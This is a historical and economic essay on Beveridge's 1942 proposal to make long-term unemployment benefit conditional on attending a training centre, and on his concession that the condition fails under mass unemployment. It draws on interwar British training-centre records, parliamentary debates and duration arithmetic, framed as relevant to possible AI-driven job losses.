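# Beveridge's Limit on Conditional Unemployment Benefit and Income Support for Workers Displaced by AI

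## What did Beveridge propose, and what did he concede?

The Beveridge Report, officially titled *Social Insurance and Allied Services*, appeared in November 1942. The economist and administrator William Beveridge drew it up for the wartime government as a plan for British social security. He proposed that unemployed people should draw benefit for as long as they were out of work, on condition that they attended a work or training centre after about six months. He conceded in the same report that this condition would be impracticable if it had to cover very large numbers of people, so he made the plan depend on the state preventing mass unemployment. The concession is newly relevant because artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass unemployment. As of late 2026 this has not happened, but governments are preparing for the possibility. If it did happen, they would have to decide what to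 ask of claimants for whom there might be no jobs.

As an official at the Board of Trade, Beveridge helped design the compulsory unemployment insurance that Britain introduced in 1911. According to Chapman's *The Development of Policy on Family Allowances and National Insurance*, it first paid seven shillings a week for at most 15 weeks a year, in a few trades prone to slumps, such as shipbuilding and engineering. An Act of 1920 extended it to nearly all manual workers. By 1941 the country had three mutually exclusive unemployment benefits, and seven government departments were involved in paying social security. That year the government appointed Beveridge to review the system, and his report sold more than half a million copies.

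Workers earn a contributory benefit by paying insurance contributions, and they receive it regardless of their other income or savings. A means test restricts a benefit to people whose income and savings fall below a set level. Conditionality makes a benefit depend on what the claimant does, such as searching for work, accepting a job or attending training. A government can use either a means test or conditionality without the other. Beveridge wanted to abolish the means test for unemployed people who had paid their contributions and, in exchange, to place stricter conditions on their conduct.

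Beveridge believed that the public wanted "benefit in return for contributions, rather than free allowances from the State". A later history of benefits for the unemployed, *The Beveridge Report and the postwar reforms*, connects this passage with hatred of the household means test in the 1930s. In *Summary of Plan For Social Security*, Beveridge proposed that employees pay a flat contribution, higher for men than for women, and draw a flat benefit regardless of their previous earnings. A couple would get more than a single person. He meant the benefit to cover subsistence by itself in all normal cases.

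### Benefit for as long as unemployment lasts

The organisations that gave evidence to Beveridge disagreed about how long an insurance fund should pay benefit. According to *The Beveridge Report and the postwar reforms*, the Trades Union Congress, the Liberal Parliamentary Party and the Fabian Society favoured benefit of indefinite duration. The National Labour Organisation, the research body Political and Economic Planning and the National Council of Women wanted six months of insurance followed by means-tested assistance. Groups on both sides supported conditions. The Fabians wrote of the citizen's "profound reciprocal obligation" to help restore his own earning power, and accepted that someone would have to penalise the "slacker". The National Labour Organisation wanted benefit to depend on attendance at a Ministry of Labour training centre, and to be suspended for six weeks if the claimant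 failed to comply.

Beveridge opposed a time limit on unemployment benefit. In paragraphs 129 to 132 of the report (*Changes 7-13 Disability & Unemployment Benefits*), he argued that a household's need for income tends to rise as unemployment continues, because savings run out and the family can no longer put off buying clothes and equipment. The existing system took little account of this. Once a worker had used up his insurance benefit, officials referred him to assistance, which was means-tested and normally offered only money. Beveridge considered it "wrong in principle" to reduce a person's income because unemployment had lasted for a certain period.

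He thought it equally wrong to ignore how an unlimited promise might affect the people who relied on it. He wrote that most men who had gained the habit of work would rather work than be idle, but preferred to work in ways they were used to. Getting a job might mean learning something unfamiliar or leaving friends. If benefits were enough to live on and had no end, men, "as creatures who adapt themselves to circumstances, may settle down to them". The concern was greater than in the past because his benefits would be the first in British insurance to cover subsistence without other means. He therefore matched the state's undertaking to pay with the citizen's obligation to seek and accept reasonable work and to cooperate in measures against "habituation to idleness". He thought the obligation should be stronger when the benefit was higher.

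Two rules for the unemployed followed from this. Claimants could not hold out indefinitely for their usual kind of work, or for work near home, if there was a job they could do at the standard wage. And under the training condition, people who had been out of work for a certain period would have to attend a work or training centre to stay on benefit. Beveridge wanted this condition to keep people from growing used to idleness and to improve their capacity for earning. He added that it would expose the relatively few claimants who had concealed earnings, but called that "an altogether minor reason". Ministers, however, later judged the proposal almost wholly as a device against abuse.

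Beveridge's formal scheme, set out in paragraphs 326 to 328 of *Benefits And Other Insurance Payments*, divides a spell of unemployment into two stages. The first, the unconditional period, would normally last six months. The word "unconditional" is a little misleading, since only the training condition was absent. Claimants would still have to prove they were unemployed, by signing a register or in some other way, and be ready to accept suitable work. They would be disqualified if they refused suitable work, left a job without just cause or lost it through misconduct. In the second stage, the payment would continue without a means test, throughout working age if necessary, provided the claimant attended a centre "as required". Claimants disqualified for not attending would have to fall back on national assistance, which was means-tested.

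Six months was an average that the government could adjust. The Minister for Social Security could lengthen the unconditional period for everyone "on the ground of a general depression of trade". Regulations could shorten it for people below adult age. Beveridge would ideally have given boys and girls no unconditional benefit, so that they spent any time out of work in further training. Men with good contribution records who had claimed little might receive extra days, though he marked this rule as provisional.

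Beveridge did not explain why the period should lengthen in a depression. He may have thought that six months without a job is weaker evidence about a person when jobs are few, or he may have wanted to avoid a rush on the training centres. He set no upper limit on the extension, so as the scheme was worded, a Minister could have postponed the training condition for the length of a slump.

### The five reasons for Assumption C

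Beveridge rested the whole plan on three assumptions. Assumption A was children's allowances, and Assumption B was a comprehensive health service. Assumption C was that the state would maintain employment and prevent mass and prolonged unemployment. He gave five reasons why a satisfactory scheme of social insurance needed Assumption C (*Maintenance Of Employment*, paragraph 440).

Beveridge began with the training condition. He had proposed the work or training centre because, he wrote, cash as of right was satisfactory only for short periods, after which "complete idleness even on an income demoralises". In the next sentence he conceded that the proposal is impracticable if officials have to apply it to men "by the million or the hundred thousand".

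He then turned to the offer-of-work test, in which an official checks that a claimant is involuntarily unemployed by offering them a suitable job and seeing whether they accept. Beveridge called this the only satisfactory test of unemployment, but it works only while there are jobs to offer. In mass unemployment, governments resort instead to elaborate contribution conditions and devices like the Anomalies Regulations, interwar rules that restricted the claims of groups such as married women.

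A third reason concerned sick and injured people. Beveridge argued that those who draw compensation during mass unemployment "feel no urge to get well for idleness", whereas a strong demand for labour, as in war, encourages them to recover. Strong demand also gives people with partial infirmities such as deafness a chance of a useful career.

Beveridge's fourth reason, which he called the most important, was that income security provides so inadequately for human happiness that proposing it as the only or main measure of reconstruction "hardly seems worth doing". He wanted the government to announce that it would use the powers of the state, as far as proved necessary, to give everyone a reasonable chance of productive employment, though he did not ask it to promise unbroken work. His last reason was that unemployment raises spending on benefit while shrinking the national income that pays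 for it, and he feared that such waste might make a heavy bill unaffordable.

These arguments are independent of one another. More centres and instructors might in principle solve the training problem, and a richer country might find the money. Neither would have satisfied Beveridge on his most important point, since he would still have objected to a society that paid and trained its unemployed efficiently but had no work for them.

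### What Assumption C required

Beveridge expected some unemployment to continue, and in paragraph 441 he listed the causes: seasonal trades, the changing fortunes of firms and industries, a trade cycle that nobody had yet learned to control fully, and Britain's dependence on exports. Assumption C required the end of mass unemployment and of unemployment "prolonged year after year for the same individual".

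Beveridge's budget allowed for considerable ordinary unemployment. He assumed an average rate of about 10 per cent in the industries that unemployment insurance then covered, and about 8½ per cent across all the employees his plan would insure. (*The Beveridge Report and the postwar reforms* mistakenly gives 8.8 per cent.) The existing unemployment fund assumed an average of about 15 per cent over good and bad years. Beveridge thought it right to hope for a rate below his own figures but imprudent to budget for one. The Spectator's *The Conquest of Unemployment* (1942) put his assumption at an average of not more than 1,500,000 people unemployed. The article was commenting on a speech at Oxford in which Beveridge had repeated that his whole scheme depended on avoiding mass unemployment.

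Beveridge also wanted to limit how long unemployment lasted. He thought it should be possible to make more than 26 weeks of continuous unemployment rare in normal times. He did not promise a return to the level of 1913 and 1914, when compulsory insurance was new and less than 5 per cent of all unemployment in the insured industries occurred after men had been out of work for 15 weeks.

Beveridge placed the question of how to satisfy Assumption C outside the scope of the report and took it up in his 1944 book, *Full Employment in a Free Society*. He claimed only that insurance itself would make a modest contribution, by keeping up workers' purchasing power when trade fell off. The effect would be greater if the government raised contributions in good times and lowered them in bad ones, although he left open whether that was practical. He called these "subsidiary measures only" and said that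 without effective measures of another kind, much of the gain from his plan would be wasted.

A contemporary memorandum, also titled *Social insurance and allied services*, criticized the assumption as too optimistic. It drew a different lesson from the years between the wars, when, it said, the number of people on benefit had grown as governments relaxed the conditions for drawing it. Beveridge had kept the disqualifications for refusing suitable work, so the memorandum overstated the case when it presented the training condition as the only condition on a permanent payment. Still, it shows how much contemporaries thought depended on the training condition.

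### The size of the concession

Beveridge's words about the million or the hundred thousand refer to people who have used up the unconditional period. They cannot refer to total unemployment, because he had budgeted for about a million and a half people out of work. In paragraph 132, he made the training condition depend on maintaining employment so as to "keep within reasonable numbers the men who are likely to exhaust unconditional benefit". With an unconditional period of six months, these are the long-term unemployed, people out of work for more than 26 weeks.

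Long spells of unemployment could make the training condition unworkable even if total unemployment stayed at the 1.5 million Beveridge assumed. A rough estimate can assume that unemployment is steady, so that the share of unemployment occurring after a given week equals the share of unemployed people who have passed that week. At the proportion of 1913 and 1914, fewer than 75,000 of the 1.5 million would then be past their fifteenth week, and fewer still past their twenty-sixth. But if one in ten had been out of work for more than 26 weeks, the centres would have had to take 150,000 people, which is already close to hundreds of thousands.

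His concession was nevertheless quite narrow. It was a one-sentence judgement about a proposal that no government had yet tried in the form he gave it. Britain had run training centres for some of the unemployed between the wars, but he did not report that a scheme like his had failed because too many people had to attend. In paragraph 440 he gave no count of centres, places or instructors to support the judgement, and he named no threshold. "The hundred thousand" puts the difficulty well below the level of millions, but it could mean 100,000 people or several times as many, and he did not say whether he meant the number attending at one time or over a year.

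Beveridge also did not recommend unconditional benefit in a slump. He called the training condition impracticable for large numbers, but he did not call it unfair to them, and he did not say in these paragraphs that a scarcity of jobs released the long-term unemployed from their obligations. His remedy was to prevent the slump. If prevention failed, the plan only allowed the Minister to postpone the condition.

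### Why the government dropped the training condition

In a 1944 White Paper, the coalition government accepted the broad lines of the plan but not unlimited unemployment benefit. According to *The Beveridge Report and the postwar reforms*, ministers offered 30 weeks, with extra days for people with a good recent employment record. They agreed that a claimant who unreasonably refused training should lose benefit, but were satisfied that compulsory training after a set period "would not constitute an effective safeguard against possible abuse of benefit". The Ministry of Labour would pay people who chose to train a separate allowance, higher than unemployment benefit.

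The *Social Security Guide*, a pamphlet of the time that compared the two plans, called this a "fundamental difference" of outlook. Beveridge's plan used training to keep benefit going, while the government's would pay for thirty weeks, "and after that it stops". The pamphlet also asked whether the centres would take every volunteer or only some, a question ministers had left unanswered.

William Jowitt, the minister due to take charge of social insurance, defended the change in the House of Commons on 2 November 1944. According to Hansard (1944), the official record of parliamentary debates, he agreed with Beveridge that an unlimited benefit was dangerous without a strict check. He said that the vast majority preferred work and wages, but that a small minority had always brought discredit on the scheme. He did not believe that compulsory attendance would be an effective check on them. He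 also argued that training existed to improve people's skill and adaptability, and that imposing it automatically as "a kind of sanction or test" would do much to discredit it. He thought a time limit was simpler. People who reached it could requalify with 10 weeks of work and contributions, and "given full employment" the great majority would remain covered. The rest would have national assistance, which Jowitt admitted carried a means test, though no longer the household means test of earlier years.

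Jowitt's point about discrediting training has some force however many claimants there are. His other argument addresses only the reason Beveridge had called minor. A 30-week limit may deter a malingerer, but it does not improve the morale or skill of a person who wants work and cannot find it, and it sends that person to the means test that Beveridge had set out to avoid. Nobody in this exchange based an argument on the number of claimants. The government rejected the training condition for reasons other than an expectation that there would be too many long-term unemployed people for the centres to handle, so its decision is not evidence for or against what Beveridge had conceded.

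James Griffiths, a Labour member and former miner, replied for those who disliked both the training condition and the limit. In a passage quoted in *The Beveridge Report and the postwar reforms*, he agreed with Jowitt that the state should offer training as a fresh start and never as a penalty. But he objected to dividing the unemployed between those who drew benefit as a right and those who got it "as a kind of charity". He said that telling a man after 30 weeks that his benefit had stopped heaped indignity upon indignity. He argued that the government was responsible for finding employment, and that benefit should be a right that depended only on accepting work when it was offered.

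Beveridge, newly elected to Parliament, made his first speech there on the same day as Griffiths. He made only three criticisms of the White Paper, which Hansard's *Social Insurance* (1944) gives in full: the children's allowances were too small, the pension was inadequate, and the government was wrong to exclude the friendly societies, which were mutual insurance clubs, from running sickness benefit. He did not object to the 30-week limit or to the loss of the training condition. His silence is weak evidence that he agreed with them, since he had announced that he would discuss only three points, but he evidently considered other changes more urgent.

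### The 1946 Act and the end of extended benefit

By February 1946 Griffiths was Minister of National Insurance in a Labour government, and the Bill he brought to the House contained the 30-week limit he had attacked. *The Beveridge Report and the postwar reforms* gives three reasons why he changed his mind, none of them about abuse. First, the government had committed itself to full employment, and high wartime employment had entitled most workers to additional days, so 30 weeks should usually suffice. Second, the new insurance fund also had to support the sick, widows and the old, whom a long spell of mass unemployment would put at risk. Third, he believed the state should bear the cost of long-term unemployment directly. He was as emphatic as Beveridge that the whole plan depended on employment, and told the House that "this scheme would be sunk" if the country drifted back to the mass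 unemployment of the interwar years (Hansard, 1946).

To soften the limit, Griffiths added an extended benefit for the first five years of the scheme. People who had exhausted the standard benefit, or were about to, could apply to a local tribunal, which would consider the circumstances of the claim and local conditions and recommend how much longer payment should continue. The Treasury would meet the cost, there would be no means test, and the criterion would be "entirely industrial". Griffiths allowed no appeal from the tribunal because he feared that case law would turn a flexible rule into a national formula. The arrangement met part of Beveridge's aim, since people could be paid beyond 30 weeks without a means test, but it replaced his general right to benefit, which depended on attendance at a centre, with a tribunal's discretion.

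Some of Griffiths's own party wanted the general right back. On 23 May 1946 the Labour member Sydney Silverman moved to delete the clause that ended standard benefit after 180 days, which is 30 weeks of six days. According to Hansard (1946), he accepted that the Treasury might then have to take over the cost, but saw no reason why claimants should lose a statutory right just because the source of the money had changed. Barbara Castle, who seconded him, argued that long-term claimants would have to prove to a tribunal that they were not malingering, even though most of them were victims of a failure of state policy. She also asked why the tribunals should wait six months or more to begin if they really helped people to find jobs.

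Silverman was willing to make the right to benefit conditional after six months and to let the government tell a claimant to train for other work, which was close to Beveridge's proposal. Kenneth Lindsay, who sat for the Combined English Universities, interrupted to say that most training before the war had been "eyewash" unless it was for a specific place. Silverman agreed. He did not believe that, in a breakdown that caused mass unemployment, anyone could "train engineers to become miners or miners to become engineers". Beveridge had said in paragraph 440 that the state could not apply the condition to so many people, but Silverman doubted that training would cure their unemployment even if the state managed it.

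Griffiths answered that the insurance fund would have to pay for unlimited benefit and that contributions would have to rise. Herbert Morrison, a senior member of the cabinet, added that no insurance scheme could combine limited contributions with unlimited benefits. When Castle asked why Beveridge had recommended it, Morrison replied that he did not propose to be "dominated by Sir William Beveridge upon every point". The limit stayed in the Bill, which became law on 1 August as the *National Insurance Act 1946*.

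A Conservative government ended extended benefit in 1953. It gave contributors more days of standard benefit instead, and anyone still unemployed after those ran out had to apply to the National Assistance Board. In a debate on 23 July, Aneurin Bevan, a former Labour Minister of Health, put the number of recipients of extended benefit at about 48,000. He read out and attacked that morning's leading article in the *Times*, which argued that the payment had gone chiefly to people "on the fringes of the labour market" and that events had never justified it, because the postwar dislocation it was meant for had not come. According to Hansard, Bevan replied by returning to the offer-of-work test. He argued that if the state could not offer a person a suitable job, that failure was itself evidence that the person faced circumstances beyond his control, and that it was illogical to treat him worse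 than someone who had been unemployed for less time.

The figure of 48,000 excludes long-term unemployed people who were still drawing additional days or had gone to the Assistance Board. Even so, it is well below the scale at which Beveridge thought the training condition would be impracticable. Numbers alone would probably not have prevented a government from trying the condition in those years. Ministers had abandoned it in 1944 for other reasons, and from 1953 people whose insurance benefit ran out had only means-tested assistance, which Beveridge had hoped to spare them.

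## What had Britain learned about work tests and training centres before 1942?

By the time Beveridge made his concession, British governments had two decades of experience with mass unemployment. Between 1921 and 1938 an average of about 14 per cent of insured workers were unemployed, and in 1932 the total passed 2.7 million. The employment exchanges, state offices that matched workers with vacancies and handled benefit claims, could not offer most claimants a job, so governments looked for other ways to tell who was involuntarily unemployed. They also opened centres where some of the unemployed learned a trade or got used to heavy work again.

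### The "genuinely seeking work" test

In the 1920s a claimant had to satisfy officials that he was "genuinely seeking work". The labour exchange did not have to offer him a job first, and nobody told him how much searching was enough. An MP asked the Conservative Minister of Labour, Arthur Steel-Maitland, to define the phrase, or at least to say how many applications a week a person had to make. According to Hansard, Steel-Maitland replied that it was not his place to define it and that the authorities who decided claims would apply it to each case.

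Between January 1925 and May 1927, officials used the test to refuse 316,261 claims on the ground that the claimant was not genuinely seeking work. The courts of referees reversed 48,222 of these decisions on appeal. Hansard (1927) adds 720,254 refusals by local committees, which had decided that applicants for extended benefit were not making every reasonable effort to find work or were unwilling to accept it. This was an earlier payment than the extended benefit Griffiths introduced in 1946. All these figures count claims, and officials could refuse the same person several times.

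The number of refusals could change sharply while the rule stayed the same. Hansard (1930) records that officials refused 62,501 claims in the four months to September 1928, 143,523 in the four months to mid-January 1929, and 56,935 in the same months a year later. Average unemployment was about the same in 1928 and 1929. Labour took office before the fall in refusals, but the earlier rise happened under the Conservatives. Changes in how officials applied the test seem a likelier explanation than changes in the character of the unemployed.

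Labour abolished the test in 1930. William Jowitt, then Attorney General and later a defender of the 1944 White Paper, told the Commons why it had not worked. According to Hansard, he said the test was subjective and required a court of referees to judge a man's state of mind while getting through its cases "at a great rate". Claimants had to prove their case, and Jowitt thought that work-shy people with "rather glib tongues" often passed while honest workers failed.

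Under the clause he proposed instead, the exchange had to prove its case against a claimant. He would lose benefit for up to six weeks if he refused a suitable vacancy without good cause (the offer-of-work test) or ignored reasonable written directions for finding work. Some MPs wanted only the offer-of-work test, but Jowitt answered that workers in certain trades never received a formal offer. A ship repairer found work by standing at a particular place in the docks when employers came to hire, so a man who stayed away would never have a job to refuse. Written directions would allow an official to tell him to go. Anyone who followed the directions would keep his benefit, whether or not he found a job.

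This was a fairer test, but it came while unemployment was rising, from just over a million in the summer of 1929 to more than two and a half million by the end of 1930. Even in ordinary years the exchanges filled at most a third of the vacancies for insured workers, so officials could offer claimants only a minority of jobs. Critics could blame the repeal for part of the increase in claims, and Margaret Bondfield, the Labour Minister of Labour, admitted in Hansard (1930) that she could not estimate how many people were drawing benefit because the old condition had gone.

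### The Anomalies Regulations

In 1931 the state tried restricting some groups' claims by category instead of testing each person's willingness to work. The Anomalies Regulations covered seasonal workers, people who normally worked for only part of the week, and married women, but in practice they were mainly a measure against married women. By the end of January 1932, courts of referees had considered 200,496 cases and refused benefit in 165,060, of which 141,217 concerned married women (Hansard, 1932). In Birmingham, the first 2,044 cases all concerned married women, and the court refused 1,939 of them (Hansard, 1931).

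About 655,000 married women and widows had unemployment insurance in 1932, according to an estimate in Hansard (1936). Refusals in the first few months equalled about a fifth of that number, though some women may have claimed more than once.

In a debate of November 1931, an MP who opposed the regulations said the government assumed that many women who left work to marry, or were dismissed for marrying, did not intend to work again and had husbands who could afford to keep them. According to Hansard, the MP asked how many of the roughly 70,400 married women whom the courts had already refused fitted this description. The question was reasonable, because a woman dismissed for marrying had lost her job involuntarily, and unemployment insurance existed to cover that risk.

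The fall in registrations does not show whether the married women who lost their claims had wanted work. By late January 1932 only about 16,000 of them were still registering at the exchanges. Between September 1931 and February 1932 the number of women on the registers, excluding casual workers, fell from about 431,000 to 306,000, while the number of men rose from 1.5 million to 1.7 million. Supporters of the regulations could take this to mean that most of the women had never wanted work, but women who did want work also had reason to stop registering, because it no longer brought them any money and, in a slump, brought little chance of a job. The new means test of that autumn may have discouraged others. In Chesterfield the number of married women on the register fell from 496 to 98 in three months, and Hansard (1932) records the minister telling the Commons that he could not say how much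 of the drop was due to refusals of benefit. An exchange with vacancies could have tested whether these women wanted work by offering them jobs.

### Trade training and "reconditioning"

An official with no job to offer can still offer a place at a training centre. The Ministry of Labour ran two main types of centre for men. At the government training centres, men took a six-month course in a trade such as bricklaying, carpentry or welding. Several of these centres were in growing places like Slough and Watford. At the instructional centres, men from areas of long and heavy unemployment spent three months on a "re-conditioning course to fit them for labouring work" (Hansard, 1935). Women had separate centres, mainly for domestic service, and by 1938 more than 82,000 women and girls had taken the course in housework.

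Most of the instructional centres were residential camps in remote places. John Field, an education researcher who has written a history of British work camps, describes men felling trees, clearing scrub, quarrying and making roads. Officials believed that long unemployment had made the men "soft" and that they would recover faster away from the coalfields. Field (2012) estimates in *An Anti-Urban Education* that about 200,000 men had attended the centres by 1939 and that the vast majority were still unemployed when they left.

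The trade courses had much better results. In the year to 26 February 1934, 5,303 men passed through the training centres and 10,893 through the instructional centres (Hansard, 1934). Among men who completed the course, 88.8 per cent found employment after the training centres, compared with 16.3 per cent after the instructional centres. These men made up about 74 per cent of everyone who passed through the training centres and about 15 per cent of everyone who passed through the instructional centres, although some of those who left early may also have found work.

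### How far attendance was compulsory

Labour briefly tried something close to Beveridge's training condition. From March 1930 officials could formally require a man to attend a course to keep his benefit. In less than three months they offered 507 men from Scotland and the North-West of England places at a centre in Blackpool. They referred 58 men to courts of referees for refusing, and by late May the courts had stopped benefit in 31 cases (Hansard (1930)). Compulsory recruitment ended when Labour lost power, and Field judges it a failure in *Transference and the Labour government, 1929–31*. The numbers at Blackpool were too small to show what would have happened if officials had applied the rule to every long-term claimant.

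The National Government that followed went back to volunteers. According to Field's *Incremental growth*, some policy-makers kept pressing for compulsion, but the officials who ran the training resisted it because they preferred the more relaxed discipline possible with volunteers. It is less certain how free the volunteers were. In 1938 an MP alleged that officers of the Unemployment Assistance Board, which paid means-tested allowances, were hinting that men who refused to go to a camp might lose their allowances. The minister replied that the Board knew of no such cases (Hansard, 1938). Field describes attendance as "generally voluntary, if constrained".

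Many young men evidently felt able to refuse to go to an instructional centre. In 1938 officials interviewed 54,600 applicants for assistance aged 18 to 25, and about 43,000 (79 per cent) were unwilling to apply. The minister, Ernest Brown, accepted that many had substantial reasons, and noted that about 14,700 of the young men had dependants. He saw no need for compulsion except in particular cases, according to Hansard's *Instructional centres*. Compelling the unwilling men to attend would have required places for tens of thousands from this age group alone.

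Juveniles faced the most compulsion, and Beveridge also wanted the strictest rule for them. By 1930 unemployed boys and girls on benefit generally had to attend junior centres for 15 to 30 hours a week, and Hansard (1930) gives an average attendance of about 9,250 in one week of June. The problem of capacity had already come up in Parliament in 1927, when the Labour politician Arthur Greenwood proposed making attendance a condition of benefit for young people. The Minister of Labour objected that it would be wrong to disqualify those who had no chance of attending a centre (The Spectator, 1927).

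### Too few places or too few jobs

In 1928 the Industrial Transference Board, an official body that advised on moving workers out of declining industries, considered two possible limits on training centres, a shortage of places and a shortage of jobs for the people who finished. The centres for adults then had 1,600 places and trained about 3,500 men a year, and more than 90 per cent of their trainees had found work. The Board estimated that the distressed areas had about 200,000 more workers than they would ever need again (Field, 2010, *Exporting "people of British stock"*).

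The Board wrote in 1928 that "the capacity of industry to absorb trainees" limited how far the centres could expand. It added that men had much more incentive to use their training when they were almost certain of a job at the end, and that the scheme would lose one of its attractions if the Ministry could no longer give that assurance. However, it saw no reason to think that the centres had reached this limit, and urged the Ministry to open more without delay.

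The slump reversed this, and the Ministry responded by cutting trade training. The training centres had 2,967 men in February 1930 (Hansard, 1930). In October 1932, with far more people out of work, they had 1,984, and about 500 more were waiting for a place. When the minister gave these figures, an MP asked whether it was a waste of time to train men for industries that already had large numbers of unemployed (Hansard, 1932).

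| Date | Men at the centres | People out of work |
|---|---|---|
| October 1932 | 1,984 in training centres, about 500 waiting | More than 2.7 million in 1932, including about 753,000 who in August had been out of work for six months or more |
| Year to February 1934 | 5,303 through training centres and 10,893 through instructional centres | More than 2 million |
| February 1939 | 8,807 places in both types of centre in England and Wales, 7,267 of them in use | About 1.1 million by August 1939, including about 360,000 for six months or more |

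In 1932, for every man in a training centre, about 380 people had been out of work for six months or more. Counting the instructional centres as well would lower the ratio but still leave several hundred thousand people without a place.

By February 1939 a shortage of places was no longer the immediate limit on attendance, since about one in six places was empty (Hansard, 1939). Many young men did not want to go to the camps, and jobs were returning. The Ministry closed the instructional centres when war broke out, and the minister said that attendance had been dropping rapidly even before the war (Hansard, 1939). A compulsory scheme could easily have filled the empty places, but there were only about 1,500.

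### How much the results depended on selection

*Geographies of Labour Market Regulation* (Leonard 1999) reports that local officials "hand-picked" the Ministry's trade trainees in the coal areas, and that the centres admitted only men with a reasonable chance of a job afterwards. In a 1934 debate on compulsory attendance, an opponent argued that many of the men who went from the centres into work would have found it anyway (Hansard). Nobody compared the trainees with similar men who had not attended, so the placement rate of nearly 90 per cent does not show how much the training helped men find work.

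The instructional centres offer better evidence about selection, because their intake changed. At first the Ministry planned to recondition no more men than it could expect to place in jobs. It later dropped this limit and, by Leonard's count, increased the number of centres from 11 in 1932 to 35 in 1938. Over those years the share of men who went on to a job fell from 53 per cent to 9 per cent. Unemployment also fell, from about 22 per cent to 13 per cent, so the slump cannot explain the decline. The Ministry was probably taking men with poorer prospects, partly because those who were easier to place had already found jobs in the recovery. In 1938 only 2,580 men went from the centres into employment, most of them as labourers, according to Hansard (1939).

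A government that applied Beveridge's training condition could not have selected trainees this way, because it would have had to admit everyone who had been on benefit for more than six months, including older men and people in districts with no vacancies. The interwar placement rates for trade training are therefore a poor guide to what his centres would have achieved in a slump. They do suggest that such courses could work for some men when jobs were available.

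### Choice, cost and impossibility

Britain had trained more people when its government wanted to. After the First World War the government increased its instructional factories for disabled ex-servicemen from five to about fifty, and some 90,000 men had completed courses by the end of 1925. When it needed armaments workers, it raised the number of training centres from 16 in 1938 to 38 in 1941, Leonard reports. Ministers had a reason to pay for training in both cases, but they had no such reason for the ordinary unemployed of 1932.

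Cost had restricted the earlier plans. The Industrial Transference Board felt bound by the "settled financial policy of the country" when it reviewed expensive schemes. Making people work for their benefit is expensive partly because they need so much supervision, as Field argues in the University of Stirling's *Why workfare doesn't work* (2013). Paying benefit alone saves the cost of instructors, buildings and, in the camps, board and lodging.

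Even so, the largest of these programmes was small compared with the number of people out of work in a slump. In July 1936 nine training centres in England and Wales held 4,448 men, or about 500 each (Hansard, 1936). The government would have needed about 1,500 centres of that size to take everyone who had been unemployed for six months or more in August 1932. It might have managed with fewer if people had attended part-time or in turns, as the juveniles' hours suggest. Britain never tried training on this scale, so the interwar record leaves open whether it was possible. But the record does show that ministers were unwilling to pay for it and had little idea what the trainees would do afterwards.

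The centres would have been too few even before the slump. In September 1929, when unemployment was close to the rate Beveridge later budgeted for, a sample inquiry found about 105,000 people who had been out of work for at least six months, enough to fill more than 200 centres. By August 1939 total unemployment was only slightly higher than in 1929, but about 360,000 people had been out of work for at least six months, because many who had lost their jobs in the slump had still not found others.

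## Why does a training or work condition weaken as more people lose their jobs?

The number of people subject to Beveridge's training condition can rise steeply while total unemployment barely changes, as would have happened between 1929 and 1939 had the condition been in force. How hard the condition is to apply therefore depends first on how many people stay unemployed for more than six months, and then on whether the state has enough training places, vacancies and staff for them.

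Only insured employees whose contributions were in order could come under the condition. Beveridge would have let employees who worked past pension age draw unemployment benefit for only about 20 weeks a year, so they would never have reached the point where the condition applied. *Social Security for Great Britain*, Ring's review of the plan for American readers, puts the number of employees to be insured at 18.4 million. At the 8½ per cent unemployment that Beveridge assumed, about 1.56 million of them would be out of work at any time. The Government Actuary, who costed the plan, called the estimate behind this figure "highly speculative", according to the 1943 memorandum *Social insurance and allied services*.

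### How long people stay unemployed

Suppose every unemployed person has the same chance, h, of leaving unemployment in any week, however long they have been out of work. Of the people who lose their jobs in a given week, a share e^(−ht) will still be unemployed t weeks later, where e is about 2.718. If the same number of people lose their jobs every week, the share of all the unemployed who have been out of work for more than 26 weeks is e^(−26h). The average spell of unemployment lasts 1/h weeks.

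Beveridge reported that under 5 per cent of unemployment in 1913 and 1914 came after the fifteenth week. If h is the weekly chance of leaving unemployment, setting exp(−15h) equal to 0.05 gives an h of about 0.2, or an average spell of five weeks. The table applies this value and three lower ones to 1.5 million unemployed people.

| Average spell | Weekly chance of leaving (h) | Share past 26 weeks | Number past 26 weeks |
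|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks (as in 1913–14) | 0.20 | 0.6% | about 8,000 |
| 10 weeks | 0.10 | 7% | about 110,000 |
| 26 weeks | 0.038 | 37% | about 550,000 |
| 52 weeks | 0.019 | 61% | about 910,000 |

Total unemployment is the same in every row, but the number of people under the training condition varies by a factor of more than a hundred. Beveridge could therefore budget for 1.5 million unemployed people and still think his condition workable. If most of them found work within a few weeks, the centres would have had to take a few thousand people. An average spell of just under ten weeks would have raised that number to 100,000.

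A government can't tell from the unemployment rate alone whether a slump comes from more job losses or longer spells of unemployment, because the number of unemployed people equals weekly job losses multiplied by the average length of a spell in weeks. With 300,000 job losses a week and five-week spells, 1.5 million people are unemployed. If job losses double and spells stay at five weeks, unemployment rises to 3 million, but only about 17,000 people have been out of work for more than 26 weeks. If job losses stay the same and spells lengthen to ten weeks, unemployment also rises to 3 million, but about 220,000 people have been out of work that long.

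Beveridge's plan let the Minister lengthen the unconditional period in a depression. By the same arithmetic, with 1.5 million unemployed and an average spell of 26 weeks, he would have had to extend it to about 70 weeks to bring the number of people subject to the condition below 100,000. With an average spell of a year, he would have had to extend it to about 140 weeks, and the condition would never have applied to most claimants.

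### Where the calculation goes wrong

Chances of leaving unemployment are not constant. Crafts argues in *Long-Term Unemployment in Britain in the 1930s* that a person's chance of re-employment in that decade depended on how long he had already been out of work. This may be because long unemployment damages a person's prospects, through lost skill or employers' suspicion, or because the people with the best prospects leave unemployment first. Training could help in the first case, but in the second the centres would receive the people who were hardest to place from the start.

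American figures give an idea of the size of the error. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*, an average of 7.3 million Americans were unemployed in 2025, and they had been out of work for a mean of 23.0 weeks and a median of 9.9 weeks. If the chance of leaving unemployment were constant, the mean and the median would give the same h. But the h calculated from the mean implies that about 2.3 million people had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more, and the h calculated from the median implies about 1.1 million. The true figure was 1.7 million. No single h can fit these figures because many people left unemployment quickly and a minority hardly left at all.

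The estimate of 8,000 for Beveridge's best case is therefore probably too low. About 60 per cent of the Americans who had been unemployed for 15 weeks or more had been unemployed for at least 27. If the same had been true in Britain at the 1913–14 rate, the condition would have applied to up to 45,000 of the 1.5 million, more than five times the estimate but still below the level at which Beveridge expected trouble. In the mid-1930s, by contrast, more than a quarter of unemployed men had been out of work for over a year, according to the Economics Observatory's *How has the UK labour market fared in recessions and recoveries*, partly because the new jobs were in other places and needed other skills.

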